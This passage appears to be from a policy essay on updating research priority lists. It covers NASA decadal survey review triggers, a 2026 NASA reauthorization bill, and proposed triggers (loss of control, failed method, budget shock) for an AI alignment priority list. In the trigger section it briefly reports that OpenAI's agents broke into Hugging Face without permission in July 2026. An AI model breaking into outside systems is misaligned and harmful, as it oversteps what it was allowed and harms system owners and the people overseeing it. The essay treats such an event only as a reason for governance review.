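Continuous updating also depends on continuous funding. Australia's National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce updated its treatment guidelines as often as weekly during the pandemic, then stopped in mid-2023 when its funding ended. The International AI Safety Report's Key Updates seem to have paused after only two. A lapsed "living" document can mislead readers more than an old yearly one, because readers assume someone is maintaining it. Editors can guard against this by printing an expiry date on every update, so that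 readers can see the document is out of date if work stops.

Deciding when to stop is harder, since a quiet year doesn't prove that a topic has settled. A priority with a six-month half-life has a 25% chance of surviving a year, and one with a two-year half-life has a 71% chance. If the editors started out thinking the two equally likely, one year without a change should make them 74% confident in the longer half-life, and two years should make them 89% confident. One quiet year is still enough to move the topic to yearly checks, because the ranking panel will look at it again anyway.

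### What American space law says about early review

Some events need a review before the next scheduled ranking. A trigger is an event, named in advance, that starts such a review. American law has required something similar in space science since 2008.

Under section 20305(c) of title 51 of the U.S. Code, NASA must ask each decadal survey committee to identify events that would justify re-examining the survey's priorities. The law gives "significant cost growth or scientific or technological advances" as examples. SpacePolicyOnline calls these conditions "trip-wires".

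The committee names the events, but NASA decides whether to ask the National Academies for a new review. The law sets no threshold or deadline, so the decision is left to an agency that may not want outsiders to reconsider a project it is already building.

NASA appears never to have used this provision to reopen a survey's priorities. Committees have mostly written decision rules instead. NASA's *Heliophysics Decadal Survey* page describes the legal requirement as rules for unforeseen conditions that might lead to new priorities.

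Congress has enforced such rules at least once. A 2011 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *National Academies decadal surveys*, ordered NASA to follow the planetary survey's decision rules. NASA was to include a flagship mission, the largest class, only if engineers could scale it down and its costs fitted the budget. No committee had to reconvene, because scientists had already agreed what to do.

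This may be one reason the re-examination clause has gone unused. A decision rule is faster than a new review and leaves less room for lobbying, but it works only for events the committee foresaw. The scientific midterm reviews might identify the others, but they can't change priorities.

### What section 603 would change

As introduced in January 2026, Section 603 of U.S. House bill H.R. 7273, the *NASA Reauthorization Act of 2026*, would add "significant changes to the NASA budget" to the law's examples of reasons to reexamine a decadal survey.

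The amendment would have little legal effect. The current examples are not a complete list, so committees can already name budget changes, and NASA would still decide whether to act. But the amendment might prompt more committees to plan for a budget shock.

The new wording also leaves unclear which budget counts. A trigger based on the White House's proposal for fiscal 2026 would have started a review over a deep science cut that Congress then rejected. A trigger based on the final budget would have avoided that, but it couldn't have been applied until January 2026, when the fiscal year was already under way.

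The wording also would not have helped the National Science Foundation after the 2010 astronomy survey, because it covers only NASA and because the foundation's problem was that the growth the survey expected never came. A good budget trigger therefore compares the budget with the one the panel assumed rather than the previous year's.

Cost triggers can also misfire. Section 602 of the same bill cites audits that found early estimates for science missions "immature and unreliable". If a committee measures cost growth from an early estimate, the trigger may fire only because engineers now understand the project better. If the committee waits for a firmer estimate, NASA may already have spent a great deal.

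NASA could also change some plans without asking the Academies to reopen a survey. Section 608 reaffirms a 2017 law under which the agency's head may seek changes to planetary mission priorities when budget projections change. This is quicker, but the change would not have the authority of a new agreement among scientists.

The bill is unlikely to become law this year. The House science committee approved it by 37 votes to 0 on 4 February, according to *House Committee Approves New NASA Authorization Bill* (2026). The Senate's commerce committee advanced a separate bill, S. 933, in March, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances NASA Reauthorization Act and Weather Act*.

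By 21 October, The Planetary Society expected Congress to finish without passing a new authorization (*Space in the 2026 elections*). In the week of 6 December, members were trying to extend government funding before it ran out that Friday, according to Smith's *What's Happening in Space Policy December 6-12, 2026* (2026). If neither bill becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new one.

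### Three triggers for an alignment list

An alignment group can avoid the main weaknesses of the American law by giving each trigger a threshold, a named person who decides, and a deadline. The thresholds below are starting points that a group should test against past events.

| Trigger | Threshold | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An organisation other than the developer confirms that an AI system broke into outside computers without permission | Chair of the ranking panel | Decide in two weeks; finish the review six weeks later |
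| Failed method | Within a year, two teams with different employers find that a ranked method does no better than a simple one on practical tasks | A panel member who doesn't work on the method | Decide in 30 days; review only the affected agenda |
| Budget shock | Signed funding for the next call is more than 30% above or below what the panel assumed | Programme director of the largest funder | Decide in two weeks; finish before the call opens |

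The loss-of-control trigger would have started a review after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but perhaps too late. If the chair had waited for the UN panel's brief of 21 September, the review would have finished in mid-November, well after a September call had opened. Accepting the developer's own account would be quicker, but it would give companies a reason to disclose less. The trigger could also start a review by mistake, for example if a tester had permission to enter a system but an outside investigator didn't know that.

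The method trigger would have missed the first strong warning about sparse autoencoders, because that warning came from a single team at Google DeepMind. Lowering the threshold to one team would catch such cases, but a single badly tuned experiment could then force a review of an agenda. A sensible compromise is to mark the method as in doubt after one serious negative result and start a review after a second from a different team. Two teams could still both be wrong if they used the same flawed test.

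The budget trigger would have fired in 2025, when Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety more than tripled. It could fire falsely if a large donation came with conditions that barred its use in the call. Counting only signed funding prevents false alarms from announcements and proposals, but a donor might sign a week after the call opens. In that case the funder could hold the extra money for a later round.

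Some measures would make poor triggers for early review even if a group defined them carefully. If a group reviewed its priorities every time the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled, it would hold almost three reviews a year at the pace of 2025, and most priorities would probably stay the same each time.

Even well-chosen triggers may produce more false alarms than justified ones, because events that justify an early review are rare. Suppose one happens every two years, and the triggers catch 80% of them but also produce one false alarm a year. The group would then get 1.4 alarms a year, of which 29% would be justified.

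If every alarm led to a 40-day review, the group would spend 56 working days a year on reviews. A three-day check that rejected three quarters of the false alarms would cut this to about 30 days, provided it never rejected a real one. Whoever decides whether to start a review should publish a short explanation either way, so the group can later see which triggers were useful.

If that person misses the deadline, the review should start automatically. Otherwise they could block it by not answering, much as governments have delayed the IPCC's timetable by withholding agreement. The only exception should be an alarm raised within two months of the next ranking, which the panel can deal with as part of its normal work.

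### Common faults and their remedies

Many of these faults appear first in ordinary records, such as reply rates, missed dates and the sources that funders cite in their calls.

| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A midterm review can't change anything | Reviewers describe a missing priority but can't recommend money for it | Let them add priorities, but leave reordering and removal to the full panel |
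| Members can veto the timetable | Work has begun and the publication date is still under negotiation | Set a date that holds unless members agree to change it |
| Nobody reads the updates | Funders can't name a decision that the last two updates affected | Send each update to a named grantmaker before a funding decision; if two more change nothing, publish less often |
| Priorities follow the latest model release | Topics enter in one edition and leave in the next, with evidence from a single model | Keep new topics provisional until results from a second developer's model support them |
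| Contributors are tired | Reply rates fall, drafts arrive late and the same few people do most of the checking | Pay contributors, limit their terms and recruit a second team; if that fails, drop the updates before cutting the checks |
| Calls still cite an old list | A new call links to a replaced edition or repeats a priority that the panel has dropped | Print an expiry date on the first page, send the old web address to the current edition and keep dated copies in an archive |
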